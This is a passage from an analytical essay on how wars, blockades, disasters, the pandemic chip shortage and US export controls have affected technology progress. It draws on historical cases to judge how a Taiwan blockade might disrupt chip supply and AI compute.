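*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) offers a more favourable view of the war, based on a single industry. Ilzetzki studied 61 aircraft plants that made 83 models, using the monthly reports that the Army Air Forces collected from every manufacturer. These reports recorded the hours of labour in the last plane delivered each month, including subcontractors' work.

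Ilzetzki first shows that ordinary learning curves for these plants are unreliable. Plants that went on to produce more were already improving faster, which suggests that the government sent orders to plants it expected to do well. This criticism bears on Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, since 124 of their 152 labour series come from aircraft production. They concede that the prospect of repeat orders weakens their case for single firms, but argue that the government needed nearly every factory it could get.

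To get around the problem, Ilzetzki uses other plants' output of the same broad type of aircraft to isolate the part of demand that came from military strategy. If commanders wanted more fighters, orders rose at every fighter plant, however efficient a particular one was. The method would give misleading results if something else raised both output and productivity across plants at the same time, such as a better way of riveting that spread among fighter plants.

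He finds that each extra 1 per cent of demand raised a plant's productivity by about a third of a per cent. Productivity gains over the following year were 60 to 100 per cent larger at plants already running close to capacity than at plants with room to spare. The busier plants had the most to gain from better methods because they could no longer easily add a shift or hire more workers. Many replaced near-handmade production with assembly lines and passed work to subcontractors, and the busiest plants kept absenteeism from rising as much. Plants with both large wartime output and little spare capacity also patented more in the decade after the war, so some of the learning outlasted the war.

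Chipmakers that stayed open during a blockade of Taiwan would be under similar pressure and might well improve faster than usual. But the plants Ilzetzki studied received government help in getting labour and materials along with their extra orders. A factory that could not obtain chemicals or ship its wafers would lack the means to respond to the pressure.

### The Napoleonic blockade

A blockade's effect on technology depends on what it keeps out. In 1806 Napoleon banned trade with Britain throughout the territory he controlled. British firms led the world in spinning cotton by machine, and their cheap yarn had made it hard for French spinners to expand. The ban removed much of that competition.

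*Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Réka Juhász, 2018) compares the growth of mechanised spinning capacity across regions of the French Empire during the Napoleonic Wars. Smugglers kept bringing in British goods despite the blockade, but by longer routes, and transport costs rose much more in the north than in the south. Northern regions therefore gained far more protection than southern ones, for reasons unrelated to how well they were suited to cotton.

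Mechanised spinning capacity grew more in regions where protection had increased more. The war lasted little more than a decade, but those regions still had more mechanised spinning two generations later. They also had higher industrial output per person until the second half of the nineteenth century.

Juhász compares regions, so her results don't show that France as a whole was better off. French families paid more for cloth, and spinners paid more for raw cotton, which also had to come by sea. Protection also continued after 1815. France prohibited most imports of cotton textiles until 1860, so its spinners never had to face full British competition at once. That policy applied to every region, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them, but it does make the episode poor evidence that a few years of protection are enough.

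French spinners were also catching up by copying machines that British firms had used for decades and that some French workshops were already building. British firms lost customers but kept their factories, so the blockade did not threaten the best technology of the time. It was more like an export ban on a country that is behind in technology than a war around the world's most advanced factories.

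### The cotton famine

Before the American Civil War, British mills got about four fifths of their raw cotton from the southern United States. The northern navy blockaded the southern ports after the war began in 1861, and in 1862 British mills used less than half as much cotton as in 1860.

India was the main alternative, but its cotton had shorter fibres and more dirt, and machines built for American cotton handled it badly. *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (W. Walker Hanlon, 2015) shows that inventors responded with more British patents for the machines that mattered most for Indian cotton. These included gins, which separate the fibres from the seeds, and the machines that clean and straighten the fibres before spinning.

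Prices provide a second test. When Indian cotton flooded the British market, it at first became cheaper relative to American cotton, as expected. Its relative price later returned to the pre-war level, even though Indian cotton was still relatively abundant. Hanlon argues that the price recovered because the new machines had made Indian cotton more valuable to spinners.

The cotton famine redirected invention towards Indian cotton, a substitute that was already growing in large quantities. Without that supply, a better gin would have been of little use to Lancashire. The scarcity of American cotton gave inventors a reason to look for ways to use less of it, but plentiful Indian cotton offered a larger market for machines that used it. Economic theory predicts that the second effect is stronger when one input can readily replace the other, as was the case with the two kinds of cotton.

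Patents show where inventors directed their effort, but not whether total invention rose or how quickly mills installed the new machines. Better technology did not spare the industry a long interruption. Mitchell and Deane's *Abstract of British Historical Statistics* (1962) shows British consumption of raw cotton nearly doubling in the 1850s, yet in 1870 it was only about where it had been in 1860. This looks much more like a delay than a pulse, although some of the lost growth was probably a correction after the boom years before the war.

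Indian growers and merchants with cotton in their warehouses profited from the high prices, while hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked short hours. In *Temporary Shocks and Persistent Effects in Urban Economies* (2017), Hanlon found that the populations of the cotton towns stayed below their earlier trend for at least 35 years. The shock also hurt local suppliers, especially makers of machinery and metal goods, so some of the firms best placed to design machines for Indian cotton were losing their usual customers. Similarly, if a blockade lasted long enough to bankrupt the companies that supply chip factories, reopening the ports would not restore them.

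### Computing through two world wars

Computing itself is supposed to have been immune to such events. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has plotted the computation a dollar could buy, starting with the machines that processed the 1890 US census. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he describes a smooth progression over 110 years and a trillionfold improvement, with no visible effect from either world war, the Great Depression or the Cold War. In *Moore's law over 125 years* (2023), the venture investor Steve Jurvetson extended the chart and advised businesses to assume that the trend will continue for the next 20 years as it has for the past 120.

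If this is right, a forecaster can ignore wars. Testing the claim requires good data from the war years, which is scarce. The most careful long series is in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), which covers 253 devices, from an abacus and a human clerk with a pencil to the personal computers of 2006. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 and considers the data on both price and performance reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates of an early machine's speed can differ by a factor of three.

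Nordhaus doesn't state how many of the 253 devices date from either world war. His summary tables give one median for 1900 to 1939 and another for the 1940s. The first covers four decades, so a few bad years during the First World War or the Depression would hardly affect it. He also reports that production of calculating machines rose from about 120,000 in the first decade of the century to 780,000 in the second. This suggests that the First World War did no great harm to the industry as a whole, although a ten-year total can also hide several bad years.

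There was also very little growth for wars to interrupt before 1945. Nordhaus's regression estimates that the price of computation fell by 0.6 per cent a year in that period, with a standard error of 1 percentage point, so the data are compatible with no progress. From 1945 to 1955 the price fell by about 45 per cent a year (he uses logarithmic rates, which differ from ordinary percentages when changes are this large). The most likely year for the break is 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well. The Second World War thus coincides with one of the two sharp accelerations in the series, the other of which began around 1985.

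Other researchers disagree about the years before the war. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, reports that mechanical and electromechanical calculators became a thousand times faster than manual methods between 1900 and 1940. Nordhaus puts the gain from a skilled clerk to the calculators of the 1920s and 1930s at perhaps a factor of ten. Over forty years, Moravec's figure means growth of 19 per cent a year and Nordhaus's means 6 per cent. Because these estimates of the normal rate of progress differ so much, nobody can say how far a war moved computing away from it. The long series also aren't independent checks on one another, because much of the data in an earlier version of Nordhaus's study came from Moravec, as AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* points out.

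The break in 1944 doesn't prove that the war sped up computing. Engineers had begun building computers from relays (electrically operated switches) before the United States entered the war, and electronic valves were already common in radios. But armies badly wanted fast calculation and paid for it. The museum's *Timeline of Computer History* describes a machine with 440 relays that Bell Laboratories completed in 1943 to help the US Army test a device for aiming guns. The war affected computing largely by sharply increasing demand from governments whose laboratories the enemy couldn't reach.

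Inventors in Germany and the countries it occupied had a different experience. Konrad Zuse built the Z3 in Berlin, which Kurzweil calls the first working programmable digital computer in *Turing's Prophecy*. The German Aircraft Research Institute then withdrew its funding because its chief engineer saw nothing in German aircraft that calculation could improve. A bombing raid later destroyed the machine. Curt Herzstark, an Austrian engineer, had designed a mechanical pocket calculator before the war. The Nazis arrested him in 1943, and he refined the design as a prisoner in the Buchenwald concentration camp.

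A worldwide chart shows none of these interruptions because the leading work moved to other countries. British codebreakers and American universities built the next important machines, and Kurzweil's line continues through them. Cold War restrictions on technology exports don't show up either, because they held back the Soviet bloc while the leading machines came from the United States. The smooth line is evidence that progress can continue after one country falls behind, when others can take over.

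### How a chart can hide a war

Kurzweil's and Jurvetson's charts include only the best machine of each period. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) applies the same rule to six measures of computing, storage and communication, keeping a machine only if no earlier one in its data had outperformed it. This makes sense because the historical data have many gaps, and a list of world records is still a well-defined series when ordinary machines are missing.

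But a series of records can never fall. If the best computer of 1939 remained the best until 1946, the chart would have no points in between, and a line between the two would slope steadily upwards across seven years without improvement. If a war closed most factories but one laboratory built a faster machine, the chart would show uninterrupted progress. Jurvetson mentions "thousands of invisible dots below the frontier", and he accepts that the sales and profits of computer companies have swung wildly. A blockade would mainly hurt sales by limiting how many chips customers could get.

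The logarithmic scale makes interruptions even harder to see. A trillionfold gain over 110 years is an average of 29 per cent a year. If progress had stopped for four years and then resumed at its old rate, every later machine would be 2.7 times worse than it would otherwise have been. On Kurzweil's chart, which spans twelve powers of ten, that would lower the line by less than 4 per cent of the chart's height. Estimates for a single early machine can differ by a factor of three, slightly more than this loss. A complete four-year halt during the First World War would therefore be invisible on the chart and hard to detect statistically.

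Jurvetson's chart spans nineteen powers of ten, so a fall to a fifth of trend would move the line by less than 4 per cent of the chart's height. Such a fall is minor over a century, but it would be a disaster for anyone planning to train an AI model that year, and it would outweigh nearly everything else over the four or five years that matter to most forecasts of AI compute.

Nagy and colleagues reject a constant rate of growth for all six of their series, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. Growth has sped up, but they can't tell whether it did so gradually, as in Kurzweil's account, or in a sudden break, as in Nordhaus's. They also decline to interpret any break as a technological revolution, because a two-piece line can be fitted to almost any curve.

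A chart of record machines can also hide a slowdown in peacetime. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) measured the cost of computation, allowing for new types of chip and cloud computing, and found that it was still falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s. Jurvetson's chart shows the same years as part of a 35-year run in which performance per dollar doubled annually.

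Kurzweil applies a similar idea to whole economies in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. He writes that after each recession, including the Depression, the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been without one. This would make every shock a pulse. The early computing data are too sparse to support such a claim for technology, and the experience of the cotton towns counts against it. Farmer and Lafond also provide evidence against it, since they found that a random walk, which assumes no return to trend, forecasts technology costs better than a fitted line.

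### Many producers and a safe home economy

Most of these industries had alternatives. When Britain lost American cotton, farmers in India were already growing an inferior kind that mills could use. When the United States lost natural rubber, its chemical companies knew how to make a synthetic version, and by 1944 synthetic rubber met most of the country's needs. Building that industry still took two years, which was about as fast as a rich country at war could do it. Dozens of American plants made aircraft, and no enemy could bomb them.

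Computing after the war was even more sheltered. Nordhaus remarks that its extraordinary progress took place in a fairly stable industry and in "the world's most stable country". The technology researcher Tuomi likewise argues in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that semiconductors developed under very special economic conditions. A record from such a period can show how fast engineers improve chips when nobody interferes with their work, but not what they would achieve after losing their main factories.

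Leading-edge chips have few producers, and the largest, in Taiwan, is within range of Chinese missiles. If factories elsewhere account for about a tenth of the world's capacity, they would have to increase their output tenfold to replace Taiwan's. Ilzetzki's estimate gives a rough idea of how much learning under pressure could contribute. If productivity rose by a third of a per cent for each extra per cent of demand, even over so large an increase, it would slightly more than double, and the factories would still need between four and five times as much labour and equipment. This calculation is optimistic, because Ilzetzki studied much smaller changes in demand, and a chip factory is harder to expand than an aircraft plant. The most advanced machines also come from a single supplier, ASML, which could not suddenly deliver several times as many.

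A blockade would disrupt chip designers less than factories, because most designers work outside Taiwan and could keep improving their designs, much as British and American engineers took over from Zuse. But those engineers needed a few thousand valves or relays, which many firms could supply, while Nvidia's engineers need a factory that can make 3-nanometre chips, and nearly all of those factories are in Taiwan.

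## Accidents, disasters and the pandemic in chip supply

Earthquakes, floods and a factory explosion have cut off supplies of chips or disks several times since the early 1990s. The timing of these disasters had nothing to do with technology or demand, so the disasters show how fast the industry recovers from a sudden loss. They are also closer to the AI supply chain than cotton mills or bomber plants are, and two of the earthquakes hit TSMC.

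| Event | Loss | Price movement | Time to restore output | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niihama explosion, 1993 | 60% of the world's resin for chip housings | Spot price of memory doubled | Over four months | High until about 1995, mostly for other reasons |
| Taiwan earthquake, 1999 | About six days of TSMC's output | Spot price of memory rose from $12 to over $20 | Eight days to reach 90% | Below the earlier level within six weeks |
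| Japan earthquake, 2011 | Plants making 25% of the world's silicon wafers | Flash memory rose by up to a fifth | Two to three months or more | Memory resumed its fall that year |
| Thai floods, 2011 | 25–40% of disk-making capacity | Average disk rose from $51 to $66 | Just under a year | Back to the old price after two years, never to the old trend |
| Hualien earthquake, 2024 | Under 1% of TSMC's quarterly revenue | Almost none | Three days | No visible effect |

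### The resin plant at Niihama

On 4 July 1993 an explosion destroyed a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan. Tech Monitor reported that the plant had made 60 per cent of the world's supply of an epoxy resin used in the housings of about 80 per cent of all chips. Sumitomo had a one-month stockpile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Explosion Destroys Tokyo Semiconductor-Material Factory* (1993), and most chip makers had enough for another month or two. Other resin makers had been running well below capacity.

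Chip makers therefore still had resin when memory prices rose sharply. In little more than a week, the price of a one-megabyte module went from $33 to between $65 and $72 on the spot market, which serves buyers without long-term contracts. Large computer makers with contracts paid an average of $55 after the explosion, up from $37 in May, while spot buyers were paying $89, according to a newspaper report quoted in *Slowing Moore's Law*, an online essay about weak points in chip production.

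Sumitomo restarted the plant more than four months after the explosion. The feared resin shortage never happened, and the Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted* attributed the price rise to anticipation of it.

Memory nevertheless stayed expensive for years, and *Slowing Moore's Law* takes this as a sign that the fire had lasting effects. The chip analyst Jim Handy, whom the essay also quotes, disagrees. He says that a memory shortage was already developing in 1993, that other factors kept it going until the end of 1995, and that the industry had identified plenty of alternatives to Sumitomo's resin within a week. His explanation is more convincing, because a lack of resin can't explain high prices two years after the plant reopened. The explosion probably brought forward a shortage that was coming anyway.

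### Earthquakes in Taiwan and Japan

The earthquake of 21 September 1999 cut power to Hsinchu's science park, which had 28 chip factories. Taiwan then made more than 70 per cent of the world's graphics chips and about 10 per cent of its DRAM, according to CRN's *Taiwan In Turmoil*. TSMC (1999) announced that standby power had let it shut down its equipment in an orderly way. Its buildings survived, but it had to wait for grid power to return. Semiconductor Digest reports that full power returned on the fifth day, when TSMC's output was 20 per cent of normal, and that output reached 90 per cent on the eighth. If output rose steadily in between, TSMC lost about six days of production, less than 2 per cent of a year's output.

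Memory prices moved far more than this would justify. The price of a standard DRAM chip had already risen from $4 in May to about $12 before the earthquake, according to The Irish Times' *Earthquake may damage global chip market*. It passed $20 two days after the earthquake but was down to around $10 by the end of October, and The Register's *October DRAM price round-up* (1999) described buyers left with excess stock. One reason was that production had recovered faster than Japanese and Korean memory makers expected. Another, according to an analyst interviewed by Tech Monitor, was that shortages of other Taiwanese components had slowed PC production, so PC makers needed less memory.

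TSMC's sales in November 1999 were double those of a year earlier (The Register, 2000). Asia was recovering from a financial crisis, so the comparison exaggerates the underlying growth, but such a large increase makes lasting damage from the earthquake unlikely.

TSMC began making its factories more resistant to earthquakes after 1999, according to Rogelberg (2024). The changes seem to have worked. When a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck near Hualien on 3 April 2024, no factory lost power, and TSMC had over 70 per cent of its tools running again within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day, as TrendForce reported. TSMC put its loss after insurance at about $92 million, according to Chen and Lin. The production lines for Nvidia's chips stopped only briefly.

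Memory makers suspended price negotiations while they assessed the damage. Prices barely moved, because stocks were ample and demand was weak. AnandTech's *Impact of Taiwanese Earthquake on DRAM Output to be Negligible in Q2* adds that the factories making high-bandwidth memory were in Japan and South Korea, where the earthquake did no damage. In the tight memory market of 2026, the same earthquake would probably have moved prices much more.

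A chip factory can lose more output than the length of a stoppage suggests, because each wafer spends weeks or months going through hundreds of steps and an interruption can ruin all the wafers in progress. After an earthquake in 2024, Micron had to scrap over 60 per cent of the wafers in progress at one Taiwanese site, according to PC Gamer's *Taiwanese chipmaking bounces back after last week's 7.4 magnitude earthquake*. In December 2010, a voltage dip of less than a tenth of a second stopped a Toshiba flash-memory factory. *Slowing Moore's Law* reports that the factory was fully running again after two days, but that its output for the quarter fell by a fifth.

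The Japanese earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 mainly hit companies that supply chip makers. According to *Japan quake and its impact on Japanese robotic industry*, production stopped at two plants that together made a quarter of the world's silicon wafers. MEMC, which owned the smaller plant, aimed to resume full production of the largest wafers by mid-May. Renesas, which made 42 per cent of the world's microcontrollers for cars, expected only a partial restart of its Naka plant in June. The price tracker DRAMeXchange recorded rises of up to a fifth in flash memory prices on the first trading day, but memory prices were falling again within the year.

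Many of the affected factories were intact. The Los Angeles Times' *Disaster in Japan exposes supply chain flaw* (2011) reported that the plants of Panasonic, Hitachi and others at an industrial park in Koriyama had mostly restarted three weeks after the earthquake, but were running at about half their combined capacity. Deliveries of components were unreliable, the roads had cracked and many petrol stations were still closed. A chip factory under blockade would have the same difficulty getting supplies, but in a much more severe form.

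### Disks after the Thai floods

In October 2011 floodwater rose to 1.8 metres at Western Digital's disk factory in Bang Pa-In, Thailand, and stayed for more than a month. Estimates of how much of the world's disk-making capacity was lost range from a quarter (*Slowing Moore's Law*) to 40 per cent (Rosenthal, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2012, *The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage*). Total disk shipments fell by about 30 per cent in the last quarter of the year. Western Digital's shipments halved, while those of its rival Seagate, whose Thai factory stayed dry, fell by only 8 per cent (Semiconductor Digest, 2012).

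The average price of a hard disk rose from $51 to $66, as Eddy (2012) reported in *HDD Market Recovering After Devastating Thai Floods*. Some buyers faced much steeper increases. Backblaze, a US backup company that bought disks by the thousand, reported in *Farming Hard Drives* that its usual model cost about $130 in September 2011 and $249 in November.

Shipments recovered by September 2012. Thai navy divers had helped by salvaging manufacturing tools from the flooded plant, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Lessons of Thailand's Flood*. Prices took twice as long to recover, and Backblaze did not pay its old price of 4.4 cents per gigabyte again until September 2013. Industry commentators had predicted a recovery in three months to a year.

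Prices lagged behind output partly because the makers had less reason to cut them. After a round of mergers, Western Digital and Seagate had more than 85 per cent of the market. Rosenthal and colleagues report that Western Digital's margin rose from about 6 to 16 per cent after the floods and Seagate's from 3 to 37 per cent. The market research firm IDC thought disk makers were using the opportunity to reverse earlier price cuts, according to Semiconductor Digest's *HDD industry hits reset on prices, markets, technologies post-floods* (2012).

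Even in 2013 the price was only back to its pre-flood level. Backblaze's cost had fallen by about 30 per cent a year between January 2009 and September 2011. At that rate it would have been 2.2 cents in September 2013, half of what the company paid. This matches the estimate in *Slowing Moore's Law* that the floods set disks back by two years.

The old rate of progress did not resume after the floods, as it would have if they had caused only a delay. Backblaze's *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte* puts the cost at 1.44 cents in November 2022, a fall of only about 11 per cent a year since 2013. By then a gigabyte cost more than 15 times what the old trend implied. *Slowing Moore's Law* also records a set of predictions that assumed the old rate would return after the floods. The prediction for August 2014 was 79 gigabytes per dollar, but the best price available gave 33.

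The floods are still a standard example of a broken trend. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) assumes that current trends in storage costs will last four decades, and cites the floods as an example of a shock that could prove this wrong. But the floods probably caused little of the long slowdown in the decline of disk costs. The industry had already cut its target for improving the density of data on disks from 40 to 20 per cent a year, and a recording method planned for 2010 had turned out far harder than expected. Laptops and tablets were also replacing the desktop computers that used the cheapest disks. *Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management* (2013), a report for particle physicists, said the 30-year run of falling disk costs was "almost certainly over" because of the physics of magnetic recording. The floods didn't cause the big mergers either, since the companies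 had announced them months earlier.

The floods most plausibly caused a sharp price rise and some delay at about the time when the trend's slope was already changing. Blaming them for the whole gap between 2022 and the pre-flood trend would overestimate the damage many times over.

### The pandemic shortage

In spring 2020, car makers closed their factories because of Covid-19. They expected a long slump and cancelled orders for chips. Meanwhile, people who had to work or study at home bought computers. IDC counted 13 per cent more PCs shipped in 2020 than in 2019, and another 15 per cent in 2021. Chip makers used the capacity freed by the cancelled orders to make chips for computers. When car sales recovered sooner than expected, car makers had to wait behind other customers for chips that take months to make.

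Chip buyers had almost no stock to fall back on. In a survey published in January 2022, the US Department of Commerce found that the median chip buyer's inventory had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. Demand was up by as much as 17 per cent, and chip factories were running at more than 90 per cent of capacity.

The survey found the worst shortages in microcontrollers, chips for sensors, and analogue chips, which handle power and signals. Manufacturers make most of these with old processes, at 40 nanometres or larger. Such chips often sell for a few dollars or less, so companies had seen little reason to build new factories for them. Supplies of leading-edge chips were tight as well, but TSMC had been expanding its production lines for them for years and continued to do so. Its dollar revenue grew by 31 per cent in 2020 and 25 per cent in 2021.

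A missing microcontroller can delay a car's production. AlixPartners, a consultancy, estimated in September 2021 that the chip shortage would reduce the car industry's output that year by 7.7 million cars and its revenue by $210 billion, or about $27,000 per lost car.

Toyota withstood the chip shortage longer than most carmakers. Reuters reported in March 2021 that Toyota had asked suppliers after the 2011 earthquake to keep two to six months' worth of chips in stock. But it still cut its planned production for September 2021 by 40 per cent when outbreaks in South-East Asia closed some of its suppliers.

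Malaysia, which packaged and tested about 13 per cent of the world's chips, restricted factory work in the summer of 2021. This was one of the few ways in which the virus itself reduced chip supply. The large wafer factories in Taiwan and South Korea kept running. Early that year, a winter storm cut power to chip factories in Texas, and a fire stopped part of the Renesas plant at Naka, which the 2011 earthquake had also damaged. Both events added to the shortage but were unrelated to the virus.

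Total chip output rose throughout the shortage, and the Semiconductor Industry Association counted a record 1.15 trillion chips shipped in 2021. Rising demand therefore caused most of the shortage, although the pandemic had caused much of that rise. Lockdowns moved spending from restaurants and travel to goods, and government relief payments gave households more money to spend.

### Graphics cards and cryptocurrency

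Gaming graphics cards became the best-known example of scarcity. Nvidia launched its RTX 3080 in September 2020 at $699. By May 2021, cards from the same series were selling for about three times their list price in Germany and Austria, according to the German website 3DCenter.

Much of this had little to do with the virus. Owners could also earn money by using the cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose price rose from about $130 at the start of 2020 to over $4,000 in May 2021. Jon Peddie Research, which tracks the graphics industry, estimated that miners and speculators bought a quarter of the gaming cards shipped in the first quarter of 2021. Card prices had also risen far above list in the winter of 2017–18, during a cryptocurrency boom before the pandemic. In the first half of 2022, card prices fell back towards list as cryptocurrency prices fell, while the virus was still spreading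 widely.

Mining does not fully explain the shortages, since Sony's and Microsoft's new games consoles, which were of little use to miners, also sold out for more than a year. Lockdowns, relief payments and mining all peaked within months of each other, so there is no good way to separate their effects on graphics card prices. A future pandemic might not coincide with a cryptocurrency boom, so the tripling of card prices is a poor guide to how much one would raise them.

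Published price-performance trends do not capture these premiums, because Epoch AI's series starts in 2023 and Del Sozzo and colleagues use release prices. Someone who paid three times the list price got a third of the performance per dollar that they would have got at list price. If performance per dollar doubles every two years, that is a loss of more than three years' progress. The loss was temporary, since most of the premium had gone by the middle of 2022.

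AI developers mostly did not buy the same chips as gamers and cryptocurrency miners. Nvidia sold its A100 data-centre chip, launched in May 2020, largely to cloud companies and server makers, and gamers and miners had little use for it. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $3.0 billion in the year to January 2020 to $10.6 billion in the year to January 2022, although part of the increase came from buying Mellanox, a networking company.

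Training compute kept growing too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020, Google's PaLM 2.5 × 10²⁴ in April 2022 and OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, about 2 × 10²⁵. Compute grew roughly threefold a year from GPT-3 to PaLM, but 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which is close to the long-run rate. The slower growth before PaLM might reflect scarce chips or, equally, what a handful of companies chose to train, and three models are too few to tell. If the pandemic did hold back the largest training runs, they had caught up by 2023.

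### Who gets the chips in a shortage

Customers can carry on as normal only until their inventories run out, so the amount of supply lost is a poor predictor of how much harm a disruption does. In 1993, chip makers had one or two months of resin, which gave them time to find other suppliers. A car maker with five days of microcontrollers has to stop its assembly line if supply is interrupted for a week. Inventories matter in the same way for any input that can't be replaced quickly, such as neon or helium.

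Once stocks run low, other producers may be able to make more. The resin makers could in 1993. After an earthquake in December 2025, Taiwanese chip makers offset their losses with spare capacity and inventory, according to TrendForce's *Dec. 27 Taiwan Quake*. The disk industry could not replace a third of its output this way in 2011, and chip makers had little room to increase production in 2021 because their factories were nearly full.

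Customers can also switch to substitutes. Backblaze bought other brands of disk, took apart external drives for the disks inside, and asked friends and customers to buy drives for it in shops. It estimates that buying only its usual model would have cost $1.14 million more than if prices had followed their earlier trend, and that these measures saved $610,000 of that. Buyers of advanced chips have far fewer options. A company that designs a chip for TSMC's process has to redo much of the design before another manufacturer can make it, and this can take a year or more.

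Sellers handle any remaining shortage by raising prices and serving their most important customers first. CNNfn's *Chip woes worse?* (October 1999) predicted that chip makers would look after their biggest customers first. Dell's finance chief said that being a preferred customer gave his company "a great deal of leverage", while Hewlett-Packard warned of slower sales. But priority doesn't protect a company from higher prices. Papadakis (2006), in *Financial performance of supply chains after disruptions*, found that investors expected lower profits from PC makers that, like Dell, built to order with little stock. The disruption began to cost Dell money very quickly.

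AI companies would be among the last buyers to lose supply in a shortage of logic wafers. Suppose a $20,000 wafer yields 60 H100-sized dies or 600 phone processors. Tripling the wafer price would add about $670 to the cost of making an H100, less than 3 per cent of its 2025 price of $26,000. It would add $67 to the cost of each phone processor, a large sum for a phone that sells for $300. Phone makers would therefore cut their orders long before Nvidia did. This explains how training compute could keep growing in 2021 while car factories stood idle, and why total chip output may be a misleading guide to AI compute in a mild wafer shortage.

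### When the factories or engineers are gone

In each of these disasters, the people who knew how to run the plants were still there, and help could reach them. In 2024, TSMC's engineers could start inspecting their machines within hours. After the 2011 earthquake, MEMC formed response teams around the world, according to Solar Power Management's *MEMC resumes wafer production in Japan*. Even the flooded disk factory kept its staff and many of its tools.

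A war could remove all of these advantages. A new leading-edge factory takes two years or more to build even in peacetime, and it needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines from ASML, which makes only a few dozen a year. If several large factories were destroyed at once, their owners would compete for the same machines. Insurance paid part of TSMC's earthquake losses, but ordinary property policies exclude war.

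Replacing lost engineers might take even longer. Engineers make thousands of adjustments to particular machines to reach a high proportion of usable chips, and they carry much of that knowledge in their heads. In July 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona plant from 2024 to 2025, citing a shortage of skilled workers to install the equipment, and planned to send experienced technicians from Taiwan. If a war killed a chip maker's engineers, drafted them or scattered them across several countries, the company would have to relearn part of the process even if it had new buildings and machines.

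A short blockade without bombing would be more like Koriyama in 2011, with intact factories waiting for deliveries. Output could recover within weeks or months if staff remained, the power stayed on and suppliers survived. The disasters are useful evidence for that case but a poor guide to the destruction of factories in Taiwan. The slowest recovery among them took about a year, and the flooded plants involved assembled disks, so they did not have to rebuild a leading-edge chip process.

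## Export controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools

An export control is a legal limit on selling specified goods or technology abroad. Unlike an earthquake or a flood, it can last for decades, and buyers often anticipate it and stockpile. It also leaves factories intact, so they can sell the barred goods to other buyers. Two older cases give a rough idea of how far a control can hold a country back and how soon the country finds substitutes.

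### Two earlier embargoes

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced computers to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Soviet engineers had built capable machines of their own, but in the late 1960s their government decided to copy IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. The first copies went into production in 1972, two years after IBM had announced its successor. Those eight years are a fair measure of how far behind the Soviet computer industry was, but the embargo was not the only cause. Soviet factories also struggled with unreliable components and central planning, and a country that copies finished machines will always be some years behind their designers. Smugglers also evaded the embargo. In 1983, customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized parts of an American VAX computer that were on their way to the Soviet Union.

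Japan's restrictions on South Korea did much less harm. In July 2019, Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, all of which Korean makers of chips and screens needed. Samsung and SK Hynix had some of these materials in stock, Japan licensed the first shipment of photoresist after about five weeks, and neither company had to stop making chips. South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell by more than four fifths between 2018 and 2020, because Korean firms found other suppliers and learned to purify it themselves. Only a few companies could make the photoresist used for the most advanced chips, and Korean firms had far less success replacing it. AI chips and the machines that make them also come from only a few companies, so they are similarly hard to replace.

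### What the United States restricted

The United States has changed its controls on AI chips about twice a year since 2022.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for fast AI chips with fast links between them, and for tools that make advanced chips |
| October 2023 | Slower links no longer exempt a fast chip, and a limit on performance per area is added |
| December 2024 | Licences for high-bandwidth memory and more tools |
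| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again |
| December 2025 | Sales of the much faster H200 allowed to approved customers, for a 25 per cent fee |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies, and for chips sent to five more countries |

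The rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The 2022 rule applied to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992, just over the limit. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as basically the same chips with slower links. For a year, Chinese customers could buy chips as fast as the best American ones, though they were harder to combine into large clusters. The 2023 rule ended these sales, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new limits.

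The controls on tools limit China's ability to make advanced chips itself. The 2022 rule covered equipment for making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, as well as advanced memory. Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls in 2023, and the Dutch government had kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, therefore has to use older machines and print the finest layers in several passes, which is slow and expensive. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

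### The H20 and the H200

China had imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips by the time the United States stopped their sale in April 2025. The ban lasted about three months. The Washington think tank IFP reported that soon after it ended, Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and another weakened Nvidia chip, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 per cent to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China*.

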